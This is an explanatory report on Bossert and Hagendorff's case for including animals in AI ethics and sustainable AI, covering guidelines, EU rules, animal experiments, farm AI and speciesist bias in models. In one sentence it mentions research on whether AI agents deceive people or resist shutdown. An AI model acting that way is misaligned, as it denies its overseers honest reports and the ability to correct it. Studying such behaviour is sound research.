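# Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff on animals in AI research and sustainable AI

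## Why Bossert and Hagendorff want AI ethics to include animals

The ethicists Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff argue that AI ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies how people should build and use artificial intelligence, wrongly leaves out animals. By "animals" they mean sentient non-human animals, those that can experience things such as pain and pleasure. They are concerned with individual animals, so a guideline that protects "the environment" or a species is not enough for them.

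Bossert is an ethicist and political philosopher. According to her University of Vienna profile, she is a postdoctoral researcher in the Philosophy of Media and Technology group and wrote her doctoral thesis on an animal-ethical theory of sustainable development. She taught a seminar there on the ethics of animals and technology in the summer of 2026, according to the university's course listing. Hagendorff's work has moved closer to the technical side of AI. He leads the AI safety research group at the University of Stuttgart, where he runs experiments on how AI agents behave, such as whether they deceive people or resist shutdown. His university page also lists two papers, from 2023 and 2025, on bias against animals in AI.

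Bossert and Hagendorff make their case in two joint papers. In *Animals and AI. The role of animals in AI research and application* (2021), they set out to survey how AI research and AI systems involve animals and to evaluate this ethically. In *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023), they extend the case to the debate about sustainable AI, which covers both the environmental and social harms of AI and its use to make other activities more sustainable. This report relies only on later descriptions of the 2021 article, by its authors and other scholars.

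### The basic argument

Bossert and Hagendorff give the ethical premises of their argument while discussing sustainability, and the factual one while discussing AI ethics. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Sentient animals have interests, at the very least in being free from pain and in feeling positive emotions.
2. Anyone who judges whether an action is right or wrong must consider every interest that the action affects.
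3. The development and use of AI affects the interests of animals.
4. So anyone who judges the development and use of AI must consider the interests of animals.

Bossert and Hagendorff reserve moral consideration for interests in a strong sense, those that a being has itself and that bear on its own well-being. Clean oil is in a car engine's interest only in a weak sense, because it helps the engine run better but nothing matters to the engine.

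Bossert and Hagendorff call sentience the prerequisite for having such interests. That alone implies only that beings without sentience lack them. The argument also needs the claim that sentient animals do have interests, which they assert separately, citing work on animal minds. This claim is fairly easy to defend for vertebrates, because their nervous systems resemble ours and painkillers reduce their reactions to injury. The evidence is also good for octopuses, fair for crabs and lobsters, and thin for most other invertebrates. A reader who doubts that insects feel anything can therefore still accept the argument for pigs and mice.

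The requirement to consider every affected interest rules out anthropocentrism, the view that only human interests count for their own sake. Someone who protects a forest solely so that future people can enjoy it is still anthropocentric. Bossert and Hagendorff instead defend sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings count morally for their own sake. They also reject speciesism, which means giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species. Giving less weight to a fish's wound than to the same wound in a human is not speciesist if the reason is a belief that the fish suffers less. That belief is about the fish's experience, and evidence could prove it wrong.

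None of this settles how much an animal's interests weigh against a human's. Bossert and Hagendorff concede in a footnote that questions of weight and priority are more complicated and need their own principles. But they reply that the same is true among humans, where nobody treats the difficulty of weighing one person's interests against another's as a reason to exclude someone from the start. Their conclusion is modest and therefore easy to accept, since anyone who gives animals any weight has to agree that they belong in AI ethics. Two people who accept it can still disagree about nearly every actual use of AI.

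### A field built around humans

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of AI ethics guidelines, which share much the same principles. Bossert and Hagendorff list eight: fairness, transparency, non-maleficence (not doing harm), accountability, privacy, autonomy, well-being and sustainability. Guideline authors nearly always have humans in mind. So do researchers in AI alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Bossert and Hagendorff object that a system that also affects animals should not be aligned with human interests alone.

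In 2022, the philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse reviewed hundreds of AI ethics papers and found only four that dealt in a general way with AI's effects on animals, including Bossert and Hagendorff's 2021 article. Of 68 published statements of AI ethics, two arguably covered animals, because they mentioned "sentient beings". Singer and Tse also reviewed the materials of 71 university courses and found one that touched on wildlife preservation and none that addressed the welfare of individual animals.

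Philosophers have written more on the subject since then, but in *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026), of Utrecht University's veterinary faculty, finds little change among the people who build and use the technology. Giersberg notes that when people in animal agriculture bring up fairness, trust or privacy, they are talking about farmers' interests.

Hagendorff offered an explanation for the omission in an article he wrote alone in 2021. He argued that AI ethicists gravitate to problems that engineers can measure and fix, such as explaining a model's output or protecting personal data. He said they pay much less attention to harms to outsiders, among whom he counted animals, badly paid data workers and damaged ecosystems.

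Bossert and Hagendorff hold that all the usual principles of AI ethics except transparency, accountability and privacy call for the inclusion of animals. They name fairness, well-being and sustainability as ideas that overlap with animal ethics. Non-maleficence is an obvious addition, since animals can suffer harm. Autonomy is also included by implication, because they do not exempt it, though they do not discuss it.

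They give no reasons for the three exemptions, and other scholars draw the line elsewhere. Giersberg cites research that finds a biological basis for privacy in animals as well as humans, and thinks both privacy and dignity deserve a closer look, but does not decide whether either should extend to animals. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, include transparency and accountability among the principles that guideline authors might connect to animal protection. This disagreement may be partly about wording. A cow cannot ask for an explanation or lodge a complaint, so nobody can be transparent or accountable to her in the ordinary way. But a company can still be accountable to regulators or the public for what its system does to her, and the argument for including animals gives no reason to exempt it.

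### Is this not a job for animal ethics?

In his 2021 solo article, Hagendorff answered the objection that AI ethicists should leave animals to animal ethicists, who have long written about farms and laboratories, because a field that takes on everything will do nothing well. He replied that AI ethicists do not respect such borders anywhere else. They write about algorithmic discrimination rather than leaving it to social or business ethics, and about autonomous weapons and medical decisions by machine even though military and medical ethics exist. He asked them to take up only problems directly tied to AI, such as animal experiments that scientists run to design more brain-like software, rather than rebuild the foundations of animal ethics.

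Hagendorff's reply appeals to consistency, so a sceptic could answer it by leaving weapons to military ethicists too. The reply also lacks a positive test for what belongs in the field. Giersberg borrows one from other ethicists, under which a question belongs in AI ethics if it needs new concepts, or if it is an old question that AI has made more urgent or raised the stakes of. She thinks that animal welfare can qualify in the second way, because AI may bring different or more severe threats to it. The test excludes questions that are really about something else and have only a marginal AI angle. Giersberg reports that researchers are known to attach such angles to their questions, and that this is a problem in the field.

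### Objections to putting animals in the guidelines

Coghlan and colleagues, three researchers in computing and law at the University of Melbourne, defend a more practical proposal. They argue that the people who write AI ethics guidelines should mention animals explicitly and take their interests seriously. They organize their argument around five objections.

Some people doubt that AI affects animals much. This challenges the factual premise of the basic argument, and is the easiest of the five challenges to answer. Coghlan and colleagues point to AI in farming, research, wildlife control and language models, and stress that AI can help or harm animals, since similar tools can be used to protect wild animals or to hunt them. Their list of animal interests is also longer than Bossert and Hagendorff's minimum. It includes relationships, activities that an animal wants to pursue and not dying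 early, so they can count more kinds of harm.

Others deny that humans have any duties to animals, often because they think moral status requires rationality or self-consciousness. Coghlan and colleagues reply that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, whether or not the dog is rational, whereas smashing a computer wrongs at most its owner. Some humans with severe mental impairments also lack rationality, and few people would say that they have no moral value of their own. Coghlan and colleagues also give two grounds for duties that do not depend on sentience alone. People owe more to animals they have made dependent on them, such as pets and farmed animals, and protecting animals often protects humans too, for example from pandemics that begin on farms.

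The objection that human needs come first is harder to answer, because a person can accept every step of the basic argument and still make it. The philosopher Mary Midgley called this attitude "relative dismissal": animals count in principle, but in practice something human always outweighs them. Coghlan and colleagues borrow her reply that compassion is not a scarce fluid that runs out if people use it on animals. They note that early campaigners for animals also fought for the rights of women and children. They add that laws against cruelty burden humans little, and that billions of animals suffer badly enough for their needs to be urgent too. These replies work against the claim that human interests *always* win, but they are weaker when human and animal interests really conflict, as when a system makes meat cheaper by making the animals' lives worse. Settling such a case requires deciding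 how much weight each interest should get, which the basic argument leaves open.

People disagree far more about the treatment of animals than about the treatment of humans, but Coghlan and colleagues argue that guideline authors need not stay neutral for that reason. A disputed moral view can still be correct, they say, and respect for other people's opinions does not require silence when someone stands to suffer serious harm. They concede that authors who want to influence behaviour may have good strategic reasons to adopt a moderate position on animals even where a stronger one is right. A guideline written on that basis could mention animals but require very little.

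The last objection is to ethics guidelines in general, which critics regard as ineffective, or worse, as a way for companies to look ethical and delay real regulation. Coghlan and colleagues take this seriously, citing an experiment in which reading a professional code of ethics had no apparent effect on how software engineers and students answered ethical questions about technology. Their main answer is that animals are so easily overlooked that mentioning them publicly is worth the risk of hypocrisy. They also argue that staff can hold a company to its published values, as Google employees did when they protested against a military AI project, and that lawmakers often draw on voluntary guidelines when writing binding rules. Evidence will not settle the first answer, which is a judgement about priorities, but the claim about lawmakers is easier to check, most obviously in the European Union.

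### What guidelines and EU rules contain on animals

Most general AI ethics guidelines don't mention animals. Coghlan and colleagues found no mention of them in the G20's guidelines, and report that technology companies such as Microsoft and Google typically leave them out too. The OECD refers to "people and planet", and the Australian government to environmental well-being. In practice, such phrases tend to mean the energy, water and materials that AI consumes, so a developer can follow them without considering any individual animal.

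A few bodies have gone further. UNESCO mentions animal welfare in the preamble to its recommendation on AI, and the engineers' association IEEE mentions animals in its introductory material but not in its list of principles. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group asked developers to consider risks "to the environment or to animals". The Montréal Declaration, which grew out of citizens' deliberations in 2017, has the strongest wording. Its first principle is that AI must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings.

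The European Union's 2019 guidelines, which mentioned animals, fed into the binding *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), but Coghlan and colleagues report that the Act as adopted does not mention animals. Article 1 commits the law to "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how its rules take effect, and the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* still opens with the same "human-centric" purpose.

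Animals appear again, in a smaller role, in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Coghlan and colleagues attribute the inclusion of animals to people who pressed the drafters for it and could cite the 2019 guidelines in support. This is some evidence for their view that soft rules can prepare the way for harder ones, although the result in this case was another voluntary document.

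The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page includes "non-human welfare" only as one item, between the environment and economic security, in a long list of examples that companies will draw on when they identify possible systemic risks. It is not among the four risks the drafters specify for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that did consider animals would then have to ask whether the risk had the essential features of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

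The chapter also applies to very few companies. Its chairs assumed when writing it that five to fifteen providers of the most advanced models would fall under these obligations. It covers those providers' models, not the AI systems that others build, so the maker of a camera system that watches pigs in a barn has no duties under it.

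## How AI research and AI systems affect animals

Bossert and Hagendorff's argument for including animals depends on the factual premise that AI affects animals' interests. They and their co-authors look for these effects in laboratories whose findings inform AI design, on farms that use AI to manage animals, and in AI models that pick up human attitudes to animals from their training data. The evidence is much stronger in some of these areas than in others.

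### Animal experiments behind AI

Several basic ideas in modern AI came partly from research on animals. In his 2021 solo article, Hagendorff starts with the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Rosenblatt relied on what scientists knew about nerve cells, much of which they had learned from animal experiments. A nerve cell receives signals from other cells and fires if their combined strength is great enough. A perceptron imitates this by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the results, and outputting 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. It learns by adjusting the weights when its answer is wrong. Today's neural networks consist of many layers of similar units.

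Research on cats partly inspired convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition system. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the cat's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Each cell responded to light in only a small patch of the visual field, and many responded best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Similarly, the first layer of a convolutional network detects simple patterns such as edges in small patches of an image, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects.

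Reinforcement learning draws on animal psychology. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes and found that they learned to repeat the actions that had got them out. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards.

Recording from a living brain usually requires surgery. As Hagendorff describes it, researchers clamp the animal's head in place, drill into the skull and remove a piece of bone to expose the brain. They have to anaesthetize the animal, but he thinks we must assume that it suffers severe and prolonged pain afterwards, as well as distress from captivity and the behavioural tests that follow. He infers this and doesn't cite measurements of pain in these experiments. The animal's pain also depends a lot on how well the laboratory treats it after the operation, which he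 doesn't discuss.

Hagendorff objects above all to experiments done solely to make AI more brain-like, but his historical examples were not experiments of this kind. Hubel and Wiesel experimented on cats to understand vision. The engineers who later built convolutional networks benefited from these experiments but did not cause them. Benefiting may raise its own moral questions, but refusing to use the findings would not have spared any animal. Brain research has also influenced AI less than this history might suggest. In *MICrONS* (2022), a fact sheet, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, judged that the brain had only weakly informed machine learning since the 1940s.

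IARPA wanted to change that, and the programme the fact sheet describes, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), is a much better example for Hagendorff. Its aim, according to *About the MICrONS Project* on its website, is to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reports that IARPA committed $100 million to it. The agency hoped to close the gap between human analysts and software at recognizing patterns.

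In April 2025, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues published the programme's main product, a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The mouse was genetically modified so that its neurons glowed when active. Over about a week, the researchers held its head still for 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. It was awake, standing or running on a treadmill, and watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns while they recorded some 75,000 neurons. They then preserved the brain, cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed these with electron microscopes for six months. The resulting map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

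Even here, "solely" is too strong. Bae and colleagues present the map as a resource for understanding the brain, and the first findings from it concern types of neuron and how they connect. IARPA reports some benefits for AI, including pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noisy images better. But an agency that wanted better AI paid for the work, which probably would not have happened on this scale otherwise. Whether the experiment depended on that funding seems a fairer test than whether AI was its only purpose.

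Newer projects combine AI with other aims from the start. The Astera Institute, a research organization co-founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, launched a neuroscience programme in December 2025 with more than $600 million over ten years. Astera (2025) said its aims included finding new approaches to AI, understanding conscious experience and developing treatments such as visual prostheses. Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion for brain-inspired artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and said that discoveries in neuroscience should inform the engineering. The researchers plan to fit mice with small brain implants and record them as they navigate mazes, and later to study monkeys and humans, according to *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human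 Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), an article on the website QOSHE. People outside the institute are not well placed to judge how much of this work is due to the interest in AI.

Some scientists experiment on animals for the sake of AI, and AI ethicists have no obvious reason to ignore this. The published MICrONS map comes from one mouse, though the teams presumably used others to develop their methods. Farming kills far more animals. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year, according to figures that Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) cite in *Speciesism in AI*.

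### AI on farms

Precision livestock farming uses sensors, data and AI to monitor and manage farmed animals. One of Hagendorff's examples is detecting lameness in dairy cows. A lame cow moves differently, sometimes before a person would notice. In a typical system, a sensor records her movements, and software reduces the recording to a few measurements, such as the timing of her steps. A classifier then sorts the measurements into "normal" or "possibly lame". Hagendorff mentions support vector machines, classifiers that learn from examples where to draw the boundary between categories. If the result is "possibly lame", the system alerts the farmer, who may treat the cow's hoof, wait and see, or send her to slaughter.

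Giersberg distinguishes between direct and indirect benefits. A smart ventilation system that adjusts the air in a barn to the weather helps the animals directly. A tracker that alerts a dog's owner to unusual inactivity helps the dog only through what the owner does with the information. Most health monitoring on farms is also indirect. A cow benefits only if the farmer's response is good for her, and the farmer has commercial reasons to act on some alerts and not on others.

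Bossert and Hagendorff list many other uses:

- Cameras recognize individual animals, follow them around the barn and monitor how they fatten. In pig barns, they can also pick up possible health problems without a person watching.
- In fish farms, echo sounders detect whether the caged fish are swimming near the surface, and the system uses this to time their feeding.
- Robots collect eggs that hens have laid on the floor instead of in nest boxes.
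- Robotic vehicles drive through sheds of chickens raised for meat and make the birds move, so that they gain more weight from the same amount of feed.

In his solo article, Hagendorff adds the examples of software that monitors poultry calls for early signs of disease and robot arms with cameras that debone chickens after slaughter. He also cites a cockroach farm where AI processes data on temperature, food and humidity to keep the insects growing.

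These uses affect animals' interests in different ways. Software that catches a disease early benefits both a sick hen and her owner. The vehicles that make chickens move are meant to save feed, and the exercise may leave the birds better or worse off. Deboning is done to dead chickens, so it can affect living ones only indirectly, for example by making meat cheaper so that farmers raise more chickens.

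Hagendorff objects mainly to how the technology changes the relationship between people and animals, rather than to any one device. He argues that farms need technology to confine billions of animals and suppress their agency, and that AI now strengthens this control. He also worries that using it treats sentient beings as commodities and distances people emotionally from their suffering. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Special issue on AI and animals*, a call for papers from a centre run by Dutch technical universities, raises similar concerns. Farmers may come to see an animal as a "batch of data" and lose the knowledge they gain from handling animals. A malfunction can also endanger the health of everything inside a barn that depends on AI to run.

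Bossert and Hagendorff acknowledge that developers of these systems often justify them as improving animal welfare. Giersberg finds the same attitude among animal scientists, who often judge the technology to be purely good for the animals, especially if it uses only cameras or microphones. These scientists point out that the animals don't know anyone is collecting data. Giersberg replies that this argument considers only how the animals perceive their situation and ignores other values people attach to a good life for animals.

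Bossert and Hagendorff cannot easily give that reply, because they base moral consideration on interests that matter to the animal itself, and a pig that never notices a camera has no obvious interest in being without one. On their view, treating animals as data or commodities matters morally only if it leads to something the animals experience, such as rougher handling, slower medical treatment or more crowded barns. It could easily do so. If software lets one worker watch over twice as many pigs, the owner can use the saving to look after each pig better or to keep more pigs per worker, and competition pushes owners towards the second. Like the developers' claim, though, this is a prediction about what farmers will do.

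A good trial of a monitoring system would compare similar barns with and without it over many months. It would record how many animals fell ill, how long they waited for treatment and how densely the farmer kept them. Measuring only how accurately the system spots lame cows would not be enough, because an alarm helps a cow only if someone responds to it. Bossert and Hagendorff describe no such trial in their 2023 paper. They establish that farm AI affects animals, which is all that the premise requires, but not that it makes their lives worse overall. Their answer to the separate question of whether such systems can count as sustainable does not depend on the results of welfare trials.

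### What AI models learn about animals

AI models also absorb how people describe and picture animals. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert, Yip Fai Tse and Peter Singer (2022) were the first to study this as a form of bias. Hagendorff ran the tests, and Bossert and Singer wrote the ethical argument. The team mostly compares farmed animals with pets rather than with humans, because they think it especially arbitrary to treat a pig much worse than a dog when the two have similar capacities.

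Many vision models learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which pigs and hens mostly appear outdoors, although most farmed animals live in crowded sheds. Hagendorff collected 400 photographs, 100 each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, and used them to test five models trained on ImageNet. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals, and for four of them the difference in accuracy was between 21 and 46%. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that such biases lead image searches to return idealized pictures of farms, which mislead shoppers. They did not test this. Systems built for factory farms do not have this bias, because their developers train them on images from those farms.

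Hagendorff also tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. He measured how close the words for humans and various animals were to 20 positive adjectives, such as "friendly" and "intelligent". Words for humans were closest, followed by those for animals such as dogs and parrots, and then those for farmed animals. He also asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, what different animals were good for. Its answers were companionship, hunting, herding and protection for dogs, and pork, bacon, ham and sausages for pigs. The prompt included an example in which sheep were good for wool and meat, which may have encouraged such answers.

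The most revealing results came from Delphi, a model that researchers trained specifically to make moral judgements. It labelled killing a cat or a dog as wrong, but killing a chicken, cow or pig as okay. It labelled killing a pig on the street as cruel, but killing one after a miserable life in a factory farm as okay. It also labelled killing animals in general as wrong, but killing farm animals as "normal".

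Most people who eat meat would give fairly similar answers. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that speciesist biases in AI accurately capture the views of a large majority. They still want developers to correct these biases, because a model should represent the world as it should be, and developers already try to remove racist and sexist stereotypes that are common in their data. This argument will persuade only readers who already think that people treat farmed animals wrongly. The image test is more widely persuasive, because a model that fails to recognize a hen in a shed is making a mistake regardless of one's views on eating meat.

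Hagendorff returned to the subject in 2025 in a paper with Jotautaitė and others, but not Bossert. They wrote a benchmark of 1,003 statements with the help of an AI model and checked them by hand. Each statement expresses a speciesist attitude in an everyday way, such as by praising a pigskin leather jacket. They asked 17 language models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The models classified statements about fur as wrong most often (49%) and statements about meat least often (28%), which roughly matches Western opinion. More capable models did no better. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet classified 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements as wrong.

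The 86% is less impressive than it looks because every statement in the benchmark was speciesist by design, so a model that called everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The 34% is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not test people on the same statements. People may well have condemned fewer of them than the models did, since many would see nothing wrong with admiring a leather jacket.

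A second set of tests compared the models with people, using results from earlier psychological studies. On a questionnaire that measures speciesist attitudes from 1 to 7, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the seven models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than either adults or children had shown. When the models had to give a medicine to either a human or a chimpanzee, they had no preference if the two had equal mental abilities, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee if it was more capable. The human participants had favoured the human every time.

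Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give less weight to species itself, and more to mental ability, than people do. If so, saving the human from the boat would not be speciesist in the strict sense, though it would still disadvantage pigs. They also warn that the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, and that the medicine question drew attention to mental ability by mentioning it.

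Their last test is the clearest, because it changed little except the animal. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models refused or objected 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but went along with the prompt 59% of the time on average when it was a pig, cow or chicken. They used euphemisms in 54% of answers about farmed animals and 22% of answers about the others, and rationalized violence in 19% and under 1%, respectively. The sample was small, the researchers sorted the answers by hand, and developers have since replaced the models. But the animals' capacities can't easily explain why the models responded so differently to pigs and dogs.

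Neither study measured whether such answers change how anyone treats an animal. To have an effect, the answers would have to change what people believe and then what they buy, and nobody knows how large that effect is. This is therefore the weakest support for the premise that AI affects animals, at least while models mainly produce text. It would be stronger if farmers or companies relied on models to decide what to do with animals.

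### Whose interests alignment serves

Bossert and Hagendorff complain that alignment research is based solely on human interests, which fits how developers usually describe the goal. McCaleb, for example, describes alignment as keeping systems' goals aligned with human values, and does not mention the interests of the animals whose brains will be used to help build those systems. The complaint also fits the usual method. Developers train a model to produce answers that do well by people's ratings or by principles people have written, and animals cannot provide either.

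However, people can care about animals, and a model trained on their judgements can learn this concern. The models that refused to discuss killing a dog at least behaved as if they were protecting an animal. One of the four, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also objected to 71% of the prompts about farmed animals. So "solely" overstates the results, though animals get protection only where humans already want them to have it.

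This makes it unlikely that better alignment with people will protect animals by itself. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that newer and more capable models were no more likely to condemn speciesist statements, which they consider weak evidence that better alignment alone won't be enough. They think the problem is fixable, since the models already recognize such statements and developers would only need to change how the models evaluate them. That may be technically easy, but a developer would have to decide that most of its customers are wrong about meat and leather and train its models to tell them so. Training models to describe factory farms accurately and without euphemism would be less controversial, and people who eat meat could support it too.

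## The argument that sustainable AI must include animals

In their 2023 paper, Bossert and Hagendorff argue that using AI to automate and improve animal farming is not sustainable, even if it reduces the farms' emissions. They give two independent arguments. The environmental argument, which relies only on human interests, is that farming animals on today's scale harms present and future people, so using AI to keep it going is not sustainable. The more ambitious justice argument is that sustainability rests on justice and justice extends to animals, so sustainability must include them too.

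### Two senses of "sustainable AI"

In *Sustainable AI*, the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe (2021) divided the subject into two branches. "AI for sustainability" is the use of AI to make other activities more sustainable, such as supplying clean electricity to more people. The "sustainability of AI" concerns the environmental impact of building and running AI, which she thought researchers had neglected. She cited a 2019 estimate, made when models were far smaller than they are now, that training one language model and searching for its best design could emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes.

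A system can be sustainable in one sense but not the other. Software that spots lame cows may use very little energy, but whether it counts as AI for sustainability depends on how it affects dairy farming. Bossert and Hagendorff are mainly interested in the second sense.

Like most people in the debate, van Wynsberghe takes her definition of sustainable development from the 1987 report of a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland. Development is sustainable if it meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The definition does not specify whose needs or whose generations, but the report is clearly about humans, as Owe and Baum (2021) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute point out in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*. They also reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability. They judged that 56 treated only humans as valuable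 for their own sake, while 10 also treated nonhumans, such as species, ecosystems or the planet, this way. The other 16 were too vague to classify.

### The environmental argument

Animal agriculture contributes to climate change, uses enormous amounts of land and fresh water, drives deforestation, and pollutes soil and rivers with manure and antibiotics. Crowding animals together can also breed diseases that spread to people. Bossert and Hagendorff conclude that even someone who cares only about humans should regard the industry as unsustainable, and that uses of AI that perpetuate it are therefore unsustainable too.

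The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in 2023 that livestock produce 12% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Livestock produces 12pc of human greenhouse gases* (2023), from the news agency BSS. An older FAO estimate for 2005 was 14.5%, or 7.1 billion tonnes. FAO has since revised its model, so the lower share does not show that the industry has become cleaner.

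These percentages are based on warming over 100 years. A shorter period would give more weight to the methane that cattle belch, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down much sooner. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, calculated emissions for 222 foods served in the university's cafeterias. Beef and dairy had more than twice the climate impact over 20 years as over 100, the Center for Biological Diversity reported in *Study: Climate Cost of Beef, Dairy Previously Underestimated* (2026). Livestock's share of all emissions would rise by less than that, because the shorter period also gives more weight to methane from gas wells and landfills.

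Bossert and Hagendorff's other figure is out of date. They wrote that humanity had crossed two "planetary boundaries", the limits that scientists have proposed for nine processes that keep the Earth stable. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now puts the number at seven in its *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that climate change, damage to the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and synthetic substances such as plastics are all in the high-risk zone. The other three crossed boundaries are land use, fresh water and ocean acidification. Livestock contribute to most of these problems, but the number of crossed boundaries doesn't measure how much. The main cause of ocean acidification, for example, is the burning of fossil fuels, according to DKKV's *Planetary Health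 Check 2025* (2025).

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the damage, but people disagree about the remedy. FAO's *Livestock and the environment* describes livestock as "key drivers for sustainable development in agriculture", because they provide food and income, and maintains that better practices can reduce the harm. According to BSS, FAO recommended in 2023 raising productivity, adjusting feed and improving animal health, and expected eating less meat to have only a limited effect. AI suits this strategy well because software that detects disease early or measures feed precisely gets more milk or meat from the same resources.

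Bossert and Hagendorff accept that AI might reduce animal farming's emissions and its use of land and water, but they think the evidence strongly favours making the industry smaller. Even if they are right, a tool used in an unsustainable industry is not necessarily unsustainable. Software that finds methane leaks at a gas field does some good even if the world should stop burning gas. The argument works only if AI also makes animal farming larger or longer-lasting than it would otherwise be.

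This claim is plausible, because lower costs usually lead people to buy more. If production grows by a fifth, emissions per kilogram must fall by a sixth for total emissions to stay the same. But Bossert and Hagendorff don't estimate how much AI lowers costs or how much more meat people would eat as a result.

Environmental harm also doesn't settle whether a use of AI is wrong. In *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) argue that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits, as they do with cars. Livestock provide a third of the world's protein, according to the FAO, and someone could think this justifies some environmental damage. That view would not refute Bossert and Hagendorff, who say only that such AI is not sustainable.

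The bigger problem for animals is that an argument from human interests protects some of them much better than others. Cattle produce 62% of livestock emissions and poultry only 9%. A government that cared only about the climate could encourage people to switch from beef to chicken and welcome AI that made chicken cheaper. But it takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow, so the switch could cause far more animal suffering. Bossert and Hagendorff need the justice argument to explain why that would not be sustainable.

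### The justice argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Sustainable development, as Brundtland defined it, requires justice within and between generations.
2. Working out what this justice requires takes a theory of distributive justice, about who should get what and how, and a theory of the good life, about what individuals need to live well.
3. Both kinds of theory apply to sentient animals, who are among those to whom justice is owed.
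4. So sustainable development must include justice for animals.
5. A use of AI is sustainable only if it is compatible with sustainable development.
6. So sustainable AI must include justice for animals.

Bossert and Hagendorff add that nobody can consistently include animals in justice and also treat them merely as products to sell, so a farm with no emissions would still fail their test.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The basic argument for including animals in AI ethics shows at most that their interests count morally, and Bossert and Hagendorff acknowledge that this isn't enough. Someone might think it wrong to torture a stray dog but deny that the dog has a claim to a fair share of anything. On that view, the dog belongs to the moral community but not to the community of justice.

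They recommend the capabilities approach of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum to fill in both theories. It measures how well a life is going by what an individual is able to do and be, rather than by money or pleasure. For humans, Nussbaum's list includes health, play, emotional attachments and some control over one's surroundings, and a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each. She extends this to animals by asking what a flourishing life involves for each species. A pig in a narrow crate may have plenty of food and no disease, but she cannot explore, root in the soil or live in a group. Her life is very poor by the standards of the capabilities approach, even though it might seem mostly acceptable under a theory that considered only basic needs.

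Bossert and Hagendorff insist that claims about what animals need must rest on scientific evidence. Otherwise people will project their own wishes onto animals, for example by giving hens a pleasant view when they would rather have a dust bath and somewhere to nest.

They also place animals in the ecological and social parts of sustainability. Wild animals need habitats and a climate they can live in. Domesticated animals are already members of human societies, so Bossert and Hagendorff think a socially sustainable society must consider how it treats them.

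### Does justice hold only among rational beings?

A common objection is that rational beings owe justice only to each other, because they can make agreements, keep them and hold each other to account, and a pig cannot. Like the claim that moral status requires rationality, this would exclude some humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Its defenders often respond with the "kind" argument that every human is owed justice, including those who cannot reason, because humans are a rational kind of being.

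Bossert and Hagendorff distinguish several versions of the objection. If the claim is that humans are *naturally* rational, they reply that very low cognitive ability also occurs in nature, and that being natural does not make something morally important. If the claim is that *normal* humans are rational, they object that it treats one type of person as the standard and everyone else as defective. If the claim is that being human is what counts, they regard it as speciesism. They also argue that although people need reason to act justly and to work out principles of justice, it doesn't follow that they need it to be owed justice.

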